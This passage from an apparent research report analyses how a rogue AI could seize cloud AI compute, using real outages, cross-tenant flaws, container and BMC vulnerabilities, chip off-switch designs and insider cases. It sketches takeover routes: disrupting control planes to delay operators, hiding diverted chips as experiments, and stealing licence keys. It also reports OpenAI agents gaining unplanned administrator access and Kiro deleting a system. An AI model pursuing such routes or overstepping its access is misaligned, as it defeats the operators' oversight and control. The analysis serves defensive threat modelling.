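The companies reported which regions and services these failures affected, not how many chips. One of AWS's 39 regions is 2.6% of the total by count, but regions differ greatly in size, so that region could hold a much larger share of AWS's computing capacity.

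Google's failure began in a program that checks requests against customers' permissions and quotas. Engineers added a new quota check on 29 May 2025 and rolled it out region by region. The new code could run only if a certain kind of rule existed, and none did during the rollout, so the code went untested. On 12 June a rule with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere when it tried to read the rule. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's report of the incident, and Willison (2025) quotes its main passages.

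Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered soon afterwards. In Iowa, one of the largest regions, copies of the program all restarted at once and overloaded the database, so recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Gmail, Google Drive and the service that cloud customers use to access the Gemini models also had errors. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, found that Google's services could no longer prove their identity to each other.

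The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started when redundant copies of a program interfered with each other. Computers find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, by looking up its addresses in the domain name system, the internet's directory. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that keeps these addresses up to date, one in each of three zones, so that losing one would do no harm. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses.

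Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. By then the system that launches virtual machines had fallen so far behind that it could no longer catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Launches didn't fully recover until the next afternoon. AWS runs much of its control plane separately in each region, which kept most of the damage in Virginia. But for about an hour and a half, some customers couldn't sign in to manage their machines in other regions either. AWS then disabled the address-updating program worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

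Azure Front Door failed nine days later. Two versions of the control plane had processed a series of changes to customers' settings, producing data that the servers couldn't handle. Microsoft releases such changes in stages and checks the servers' health at each stage. The servers passed every check because the crash came later, during a clean-up task, when the data had already reached all of them. The faulty data had also replaced the copy that Microsoft kept as its last known good version. A crashed server took about four and a half hours to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings.

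InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's first review, which instead blamed a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks. If the later account by Tiwari and colleagues is right, the checks ran but missed the problem, so forbidding anyone to bypass them would not have prevented this outage. Engineers had bypassed the checks on 9 October while cleaning up faulty data by hand, causing an earlier, smaller outage that disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

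Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) found that the outage affected websites and web applications most. Azure Front Door (AFD) also carried traffic for Microsoft's own management tools, and The Stack reported that at least 20 Azure services had trouble, including identity management. Microsoft planned to divide Front Door into small cells by June 2026 so that one tenant's settings could no longer affect other tenants. It also moved some of its own critical services to a separate fleet running on day-old settings.

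The failure at AWS in December 2025 was much smaller but involved an AI agent. According to Reuters, the *Financial Times* had reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system, and that the tool deleted and rebuilt it. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Decoder adds that it affected one of two regions in mainland China and that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator.

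Amazon disputes that AI caused the December outage. It says an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and the same mistake could have happened with any tool. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage linked to AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, although The Decoder quotes it as saying that a second incident did not involve a customer-facing service. Nobody disputes that an AI tool was being used during the December outage, or that the damage stopped at one service. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to its live systems.

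In the most recent of the five failures, in September 2026, Microsoft lifted a temporary freeze on updates to its network gateways, which connect customers' networks to the cloud. Many gateways restarted at about the same time and requested their settings from the control plane, just after another change had slowed it down. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that some gateways lost their connections but recovered after about 30 minutes of failed attempts by using locally stored settings. Customers still couldn't manage the affected services reliably until Microsoft reversed the change that had slowed the control plane.

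Failures this small rarely get a public report. AWS promises one after broad and significant disruption, such as when a large percentage of control-plane requests fail. The Cost Explorer outage became public through a newspaper. The known cases are probably worse than typical ones. AWS's promise covers services that stop working, so it would not apply to an intruder who left everything running.

### Losing control of machines that still run

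In an ordinary outage, it helps if running machines are unaffected, but this could make a rogue AI on those machines harder to stop. During the AWS outage, the system that manages physical servers gradually lost contact with them. The virtual machines on those servers kept running, but AWS had to re-establish contact before it could process changes to them, which normally include shutdowns. An operator trying to stop a rogue AI that night might have had to cut its network connection or power instead.

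Defenders would also have had trouble launching thousands of copies of a model to search for an intruder. That requires new virtual machines, and AWS customers could not reliably start any in Virginia for about 14 hours. Defenders with machines already running in another region would have been better off.

An outage can also disable the tools for noticing and responding to it. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had disabled its status page, and some customers lost their own monitoring. AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. Microsoft had to move Azure's management website off Front Door before administrators could get back in. An AI trying to delay its operators might therefore gain from disrupting the control plane even if it couldn't take it over.

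Repairs that keep these systems available can make them less secure. Google plans to make its request-checking program "fail open", so that requests go through if one of the checks breaks. That is reasonable for a quota check, but if a permission check failed open, an intruder could get in by breaking it.

Refusing requests when a safety filter fails can also cause outages. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 a faulty change disrupted the safety filter that all the Gemini models on its cloud share, and customers got errors from every model for about two hours. Stopping a model when its filter fails prevents people from using it for harm in the meantime, but it also lets anyone who can break the filter stop every model that relies on it.

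### Power cuts and drone strikes

Zones are meant for physical failures, and an accident in London tested them in October 2026. Google Cloud had disconnected one of two main power lines to a data centre for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The generators did not start because their controllers detected voltage on the disconnected line and treated it as a working supply. The batteries lasted about five minutes.

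Power returned to the machines after roughly 80 minutes, but the storage systems had to recover from the sudden shutdown, and it took just over six hours to bring most customers back. The physical damage stayed within one of the region's three zones, but the other two also had problems. Customers' programs moved there all at once and used up the spare capacity, and some regional management systems were waiting for responses from machines that were off. A scheduling mistake had also put two of the three copies of one Google service in the zone that failed, although the service was meant to survive the loss of any single zone. Google found no effects outside the London region.

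The Gulf strikes were far more destructive. In early March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks, drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power lines, and water from the firefighting ruined equipment. The Stack described the strikes as apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data centre. AWS initially attributed a fire at one site to unspecified objects, but later confirmed that they were drones, as Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

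The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region. According to AWS statements in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the third kept operating, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. Customers who had followed the usual advice and kept copies in two zones could lose both at once. After further attacks, the loss of a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline in April.

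AWS first expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In September 2026, about six months after the first strikes (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had first survived, and promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions.

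Two regions are about 5% of AWS's total, and probably a smaller share of its capacity. The strikes may matter more for what companies build next. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the planned Abu Dhabi complex more than a year after its announcement. UAE officials have raised the possibility of building data centres underground.

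It is also harder to protect AI compute than a website by spreading it across locations. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so developers put huge numbers of them in one place. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's Indiana campus held about a fifth of the AI compute Amazon owned at the end of 2025. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several regions, but can't keep a spare campus. In London, the failure of one zone exhausted the spare capacity in neighbouring zones.

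Even a complete loss on that scale would not directly help a rogue AI, because it would not give the AI control of any chips. A drone strike destroys chips, and after an outage their owner can use them again within hours.

### Three flaws that crossed between customers

Intruders, by contrast, want the systems to keep working. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email in Microsoft's cloud without disrupting anything. The group had obtained one of the keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, so it could make its own tokens without anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts, but because of a flaw in its checks, its email service also accepted tokens signed with that key for company and government accounts.

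The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its findings on the case in April 2024. The group had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board judged that the key and the flaw together would have let the group into essentially any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, thought the key might also have worked for other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft dismissed this as speculation.

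Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which paid extra for detailed activity logs. The department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June and alerted the company the next day. Microsoft invalidated the key later that month. By then the group had been able to read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Microsoft never established how the group had obtained the key.

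The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. It also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft's reluctance to risk another outage left a much more serious weakness in place, because the 2016 key still worked seven years after it was created.

Wiz had found an earlier flaw, which it named ChaosDB, in August 2021 in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service that many large companies use. The researchers could use a data analysis feature to obtain the main keys to other customers' databases, which would let them read, change or delete everything inside. Wiz estimated that the flaw exposed thousands of customers. Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of the report and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

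Even after that, an attacker who had copied a database key earlier could have kept using it. Microsoft could not replace the keys for Cosmos DB's customers, so it emailed more than 30% of them and asked them to do it. The feature had been on by default for about six months.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-55241, had the widest potential reach. It was in Entra ID, the identity system that organisations use to manage their staff's access to Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation has its own section, called a tenant. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that one type of internal token from his own test tenant also worked in other organisations' tenants. An old interface accepted these tokens without checking which tenant they came from.

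An attacker with such a token could have posed as any user, including the most senior administrators, in almost any Entra ID tenant in the world. Reading information this way would have left no record in the victim's logs. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within three days and later gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, but it had to rely on its own records because victims would mostly have had none.

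Entra ID matters more for compute than email or a database does, because a senior Entra ID administrator can take control of an organisation's Azure resources, which may include rented AI chips. An attacker who used the flaw before Mollema found it could probably have started and stopped machines in other companies' accounts. The Storm-0558 and ChaosDB cases did not offer that kind of access to compute.

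OpenAI's agents reached computers more directly in July 2026, when they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. They had no apparent plan to keep that access.

### From access to command of AI chips

An intruder with stolen administrator credentials would still need to find an account with many AI chips. Most organisations that use Azure or AWS rent few or none, and providers limit how many a customer can start without approval. A small number of accounts have large fleets, mainly those of frontier developers and the cloud companies themselves. An attack that reached thousands of random tenants might therefore yield little AI compute, while one well-chosen account could give access to hundreds of thousands of chips.

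Those chips are usually busy. To use most of a developer's fleet, an intruder would have to stop the developer's training runs or products, and somebody would notice quickly. Taking a small part would be easier to hide. One per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is about 17,000 H100 equivalents. At about 30 chips a copy, that would be enough to run several hundred copies of a large model, perhaps disguised as one more experiment.

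An intruder would find it harder to keep the chips than to get them. The provider can still shut down a stolen account, whatever rights the intruder has inside it, and can act fast once it knows what is wrong. Google disabled the faulty check in all its regions within 40 minutes, and Microsoft blocked all changes to Front Door less than two hours after the outage began. But everyone could see those failures. Storm-0558 went unnoticed for a month, and might have lasted longer if the State Department hadn't paid for better logs.

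To hold a large fleet openly, an intruder would have to take over the provider's control plane and keep its engineers out. The outages show that a single faulty rule can reach every region of a large cloud in seconds. They don't show that an intruder could run programs the same way, because the rule that crashed Google's checks could only block requests. To start programs on all of a provider's chips, an intruder would need control of the systems that launch machines, and at AWS each region has its own. The intruder would also have to survive a power cut, since staff can still go to the building and shut off the electricity.

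A rogue AI might manage some of this better than a human group. It could work through thousands of accounts at once and do useful work on whatever chips it found, without sending anything elsewhere. But the chips it took would be missing from someone else's job, so the AI would be easier to spot than an intruder who only reads email.

The record therefore suggests that a rogue AI is more likely to secretly take over a fraction of one large fleet than to seize a whole provider. But most of the evidence comes from intruders who wanted data and who started without the access that a cloud company gives its own engineers.

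## Do the big AI clouds share the same weak points?

The big AI clouds use much of the same equipment and software. They differ most in their chips, because Google and Amazon design many of their own, and least in their operating systems and the factories that supply them. A flaw in a shared component can give an attacker access to several providers at once, unlike a stolen key such as the one in the Storm-0558 case, which gives access to only one. Spreading compute among more owners offers little protection if they all depend on the same supplier.

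| Layer | What most large providers share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia's chips | Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium |
| Drivers and container software | Nvidia's software for Nvidia's chips | Google's and Amazon's software for their own chips |
| Operating system and scheduling | Linux and Kubernetes | The software that separates virtual machines |
| Server management controllers | OpenBMC or AMI's MegaRAC on many servers | Each provider's own version and network |
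| Manufacturing | TSMC and three memory makers | Very little |

### Chips and factories

Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of the compute at Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and the neoclouds. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in compute ownership to its TPUs, which made up about three-quarters of Google's fleet.

Chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia's 65% share and the TPUs' roughly 19% are enough to put the Herfindahl index for design above 4,500, compared with about 1,250 to 1,300 for ownership. A flaw that gave an attacker control of every Nvidia chip would therefore be much worse than the capture of any single owner.

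Google's TPUs would keep working if a flaw affected only Nvidia's products. A developer that can use several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, could keep some of its work running, although it would need time to adapt the rest. But a flaw in the TPUs' software could affect about 3.75 million H100e, slightly more than Microsoft's whole fleet.

Custom chips do little to protect the clouds from trouble at the factories, because TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. If one of the most advanced factories shut down, existing chips would keep working, but defenders could not easily replace any that a rogue AI had captured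 or destroyed.

### Nvidia's container software

An operating system passes work to the chip through a program called a driver. Most AI programs in the cloud run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and restrict its view of the rest of the machine. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so they are easier to break out of than virtual machines.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to Nvidia's chips. It does part of this work with full rights over the machine, before the usual restrictions on the container take effect, so a mistake in the toolkit can let a program escape the container.

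Wiz reported one such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to Nvidia on 1 September 2024. It allowed a malicious container to take over the machine it ran on. Nvidia released a patch 25 days later, but it didn't fully work, and a complete fix came only in 2025. In the meantime, Wiz had found that it could exploit the flaw at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole cluster shared by several customers.

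The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had much the same effect and scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the toolkit as the backbone of many AI services at all the major cloud providers. Wiz submitted the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later.

Wiz estimated that the first flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments and the second 37% (The Hacker News, 2025). These are shares of cloud environments that contained the vulnerable software, not of AI chips an attacker could have reached. An attacker also couldn't simply rent space on the machines running a frontier developer's models, because such developers rarely share their AI machines.

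But a developer's own AI might already be inside a container on one of those machines. If it could choose what the container ran, it might use a similar flaw to take over the machine. It would then need to find passwords or other secrets there to go further. Wiz recommends always adding a stronger barrier than the container, such as a virtual machine.

### The computer beneath the operating system

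Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, or BMC. Staff use it to restart the server, reinstall its software or check its temperature without entering the building. The BMC keeps running when the server is switched off and doesn't depend on the server's operating system.

That makes the controller a good hiding place for malware. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), an audit of these controllers, gives the example of iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE's controllers in 2021. It survived after owners reinstalled the operating system, and it faked firmware updates so that they appeared to have worked.

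Many server makers buy their BMC software, MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. It runs on millions of devices, and SecurityWeek lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and Nvidia among the companies that use it in their products. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker get past MegaRAC's login and control the server.

The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, or 9.6 for controllers that an attacker could reach only from a nearby network. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, an intruder could install malware, damage the hardware or make the server restart endlessly. The intruder might also be able to send the same commands to every other controller on the management network. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on models including HPE's Cray XD670, an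 AI server that holds eight H100s.

Eclypsium found about 1,000 controllers directly exposed to the internet and counted more than a dozen affected manufacturers, but it described hyperscalers only as potentially affected. Several hyperscalers, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, support a different system, OpenBMC (Larabel, 2024, *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train*). Nvidia also uses OpenBMC on its high-end AI servers.

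OpenBMC may therefore replace one common component with another. Dell's *Enabling Open Embedded Systems Management on PowerEdge Servers* gives the project's goal as running exactly the same management software on all systems. OpenBMC had its own login flaw in 2021, which Google researchers found and which had a severity score of 10. Each company can modify the software, so a flaw in the public version may not exist in every provider's copy.

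GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes another weakness in Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let someone who already controls the BMC also control a second management controller in the AI hardware. An intruder would have to reach the BMC first, and careful providers keep BMCs on a separate network.

### Linux and Kubernetes

Linux is the usual operating system on AI servers, whoever made the chips. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, assigns containers to machines, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell versions of it. The three companies differ more in how they separate virtual machines. Amazon and Google build on KVM, which is part of Linux, while Microsoft uses its own Hyper-V. A flaw in KVM could therefore affect two of the three largest clouds.

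A near miss in 2024 showed how far a compromised Linux component might reach. Someone spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainers of XZ Utils, a small compression program included in most versions of Linux, and then hid a back door in it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to the program.

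The back door had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems. If Freund had missed it, its creator might eventually have been able to run commands on a great many servers, including some in every large cloud. Custom AI chips would not have protected a cloud, because the servers that contain them also run Linux.

### The case against monoculture

The best-known warning about such dependence is *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts. They argued that nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft's software, so they were vulnerable to the same viruses at the same time. They compared this to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

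Epidemic models make the argument more precise. Suppose each infected machine attacks *c* others before defenders stop it, and a share *v* of all machines has the flaw:

new infections per infected machine = *c* × *v*

The infection grows if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With *c* = 5, a flaw on 65% of machines (Nvidia's share of AI compute) would lead to 3.25 new infections per infected machine, while a flaw on 19% (the TPUs' share) would lead to 0.95. Reducing a supplier's share can therefore stop the spread entirely, rather than only limit the damage in proportion.

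Real data centres don't mix systems like this. Google's TPUs sit together in Google's network, so far more than 19% of the nearby AI machines would be vulnerable to an attack that got inside. Diversity protects best when different systems are mixed within each company as well as across the industry.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, is the clearest modern example of a common supplier failing many customers at once. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update for the program that watches its customers' Windows machines for intruders. The machines crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines.

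The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was disproportionate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed needed separate repairs, many of them by hand.

Customers' Windows machines crashed in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so renting from several clouds didn't protect them. Using several operating systems did protect them, because the update didn't affect Mac or Linux machines. CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this type of data update to everyone at once. Google's faulty quota rule similarly reached every region within seconds.

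CrowdStrike's update put customers' machines out of action for a while, but nobody took control of them. CrowdStrike's software ran with the highest privileges on each machine, so an intruder who controlled its updates could probably have sent one that took over the machines instead of crashing them. A rogue AI trying to seize many owners' computers at once would have good reason to attack a supplier like this.

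### Do common platforms get safer?

The usual reply to Geer and his co-authors is that more people examine a common platform and one repair protects everyone. There is good evidence for the first claim. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 flaws in AMI's software and built nine working attacks. AMI then fixed the flaws and coordinated the repairs across its customers, including NVIDIA's competitors. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that security staff at CoreWeave found a flaw in Supermicro's controllers.

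The evidence on repairs is less encouraging:

| Flaw | Severity | Time to the first fix | What delayed full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132, Nvidia toolkit | Critical | 25 days after the report | The first patch was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23266, Nvidia toolkit | 9.0 | 59 days from report to bulletin | Operators had to install the update |
| CVE-2024-54085, AMI MegaRAC | 10.0 | Patch on 11 March 2025 | Server makers had to adapt it, and owners had to take servers offline |

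AMI released a fix on 11 March, according to Greenbone, but server makers had to pass it on before owners could install it. On 25 June the US government added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited by attackers. The record from NIST, the US standards agency, gives 16 July as the deadline for dealing with the flaw, more than four months after AMI's patch. A patch can also help attackers, who may find the flaw by comparing the old and new software and then use it against owners who haven't installed the patch.

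Products from different vendors can also share flaws. Moore found the same missing security check in management software from three vendors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Programmers working from the same specification tend to find the same parts difficult.

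AI may change how fast people find these flaws. Moore used language models to help search the software of 40 vendors, processing about 38 billion tokens (small pieces of text) in a month. The search found 123 confirmed flaws, though most could be exploited only with a valid password. In a sample of devices from companies' internal networks, the new flaws raised the share open to easy attack without a password from about 8% to 29%.

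Defenders can use the same method with more compute, which supports the case for a common platform if they search first and install fixes quickly. But a rogue AI needs only one flaw that defenders have missed or haven't yet fixed. For CVE-2024-54085, the slow step was installing the fix on servers, and extra compute does little to speed that up when an operator keeps postponing the restart.

### Switches and location checks inside chips

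A baseboard management controller (BMC) already lets a server's owner switch it off remotely. Some proposals would put similar controls in AI chips. These controls could help defenders, but whoever operated them would have influence over chips in every provider's data centres.

Checking a chip's location is the simpler proposal. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within about 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen trusted servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could support these location checks.

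The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China. Defenders could use the same checks to find stolen chips, but the checks would not help against a rogue AI running in the data centre where the chips belonged.

An off-switch would be more powerful. In one design that Ansari reviews, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed unless an authority keeps renewing its digitally signed licence. Defenders could let the licences of captured chips expire even if the AI had locked the cloud company's staff out of the control plane. Ansari estimates that the least mature hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

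Anyone who stole the signing key could turn this against the defenders. Suppose a rogue AI had 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, and every Nvidia chip required a licence. The defenders would have 199 times as much compute as the AI. If the AI stole the key and renewed only its own licences, they would be left with about 7 million H100e, mostly TPUs, or 70 times as much as the AI. The defenders would lose most of their compute, but the key would not let the AI run anything on the chips it had disabled. Control of Nvidia's software updates might let it do so, which makes the update system the more dangerous target.

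Nvidia opposes building off-switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another country can disable. It later developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are.

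China raised the same concern as a buyer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many governments would refuse to give another country that much leverage over them.

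Licence length is also a compromise. With 30-day licences, a captured chip could keep working for up to 30 days after the authority stopped renewing its licence. One-day licences would shorten that period, but a fault in the licensing system lasting more than a day could then stop every chip that depended on it, including those the defenders were using to fight the AI.

Splitting the authority to disable chips would make a stolen key less dangerous. Some designs would require several governments to agree before disabling a chip, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details. Chip makers could also use a different key for each provider, so that a stolen key would work on only one provider's chips. That would help only if the keys were stored separately, under different administrators.

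## Could insiders misuse a large fleet?

Insiders have stolen chip designs from an AI company, disrupted training runs and rewritten a public chatbot's instructions. No insider is publicly known to have taken command of a large fleet of AI chips. An ordinary employee working alone can copy files, but would need many colleagues to cooperate or stay silent to control a fleet for long. A company's leaders may be an exception because they can give orders, and advanced AI could reduce the number of people needed to carry them out.

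### What each kind of misuse requires

An insider is anyone whom a company has trusted with access, from a contractor to the chief executive. An AI agent working through a staff account has much the same access, and so does an outsider with a stolen key. What an insider can do depends on the job:

| Misuse | Who usually has the access | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing designs | Most engineers and some contractors | A technical lead, but no chips |
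| Stealing model weights | Staff who train the model or run its storage | Sole control of the model, but no chips |
| Diverting computing time | Anyone who can start jobs, and those who set quotas | Some chips, until somebody notices |
| Commanding the fleet | Administrators of the control plane and identity system, and executives who direct them | The chips, and perhaps the means of getting them back |
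| Commanding the models | Staff who change training data, instructions or safeguards | Trust in every running copy |

Insiders could divert chips without moving them out of the company's data centre, but the cost still shows up somewhere. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, 1,000 chips for a month would cost $8.4 million, which some manager would normally have to explain.

An insider can command the models without controlling the machines they run on. If an employee changes a model's standing instructions, the change can reach every copy through the company's normal release process.

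### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, started copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files covered Google's TPU and GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

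While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he promoted Zhisuan to investors there while an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

Google didn't notice Ding's year of uploads at the time. According to the 2024 indictment, the company spotted more uploads in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had been in those records for about 19 months. By then he had also downloaded the files to his own computer.

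A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, about twice the top of the recommended range. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

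In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That reflects poorly on Google's defences at the time, since a careful thief would presumably have done better. Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open the documents. The jury rejected this as a defence, but if the claim was true, many people could have done the same. However, Ding gained no control over Google's chips.

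### Sabotage, mining and false identities

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

Two incidents came closer to misuse of a fleet. In the first, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a research team's training runs. According to online rumours, he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips. ByteDance called the rumours greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected, but it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. By the company's account, he disrupted other people's training runs and didn't run anything large of his own.

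In the other incident, in May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It promised that staff would no longer be able to change the instructions without review, and it set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Users noticed the change within hours because it was so clumsy. A subtler one, such as a slight bias in favour of one company, might have lasted much longer.

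Staff who have diverted computing time have mostly used it to mine cryptocurrency. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov for mining on one of its supercomputers. Security staff reportedly noticed when the engineers connected the machine to the internet, which was forbidden. Someone who ran an AI model on diverted chips might not need an internet connection, and the job would look more like the fleet's normal work.

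North Korea has placed workers inside foreign companies. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Amazon said that year it had stopped over 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. The workers mainly sent their wages home, although some stole data and demanded money for it. The same method could put someone with worse intentions into a cloud company's operations team.

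The public cases of insider misuse are mostly theft and fraud, with a little sabotage. Larger misuse could have happened without becoming public, because companies rarely have to publish insider incidents and an unauthorised job can pass for an experiment. But openly seizing a large fleet would be very hard to keep secret, because it would interrupt services that millions of people use.

### RAND's security levels

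*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public standard for insider security at AI companies, and it defines five security levels. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access they need |
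| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, and the company logs sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve sensitive code changes, and the company screens staff with access every six months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A 24-hour wait before code changes, and logs that nobody can edit |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works near the weights unsupervised |

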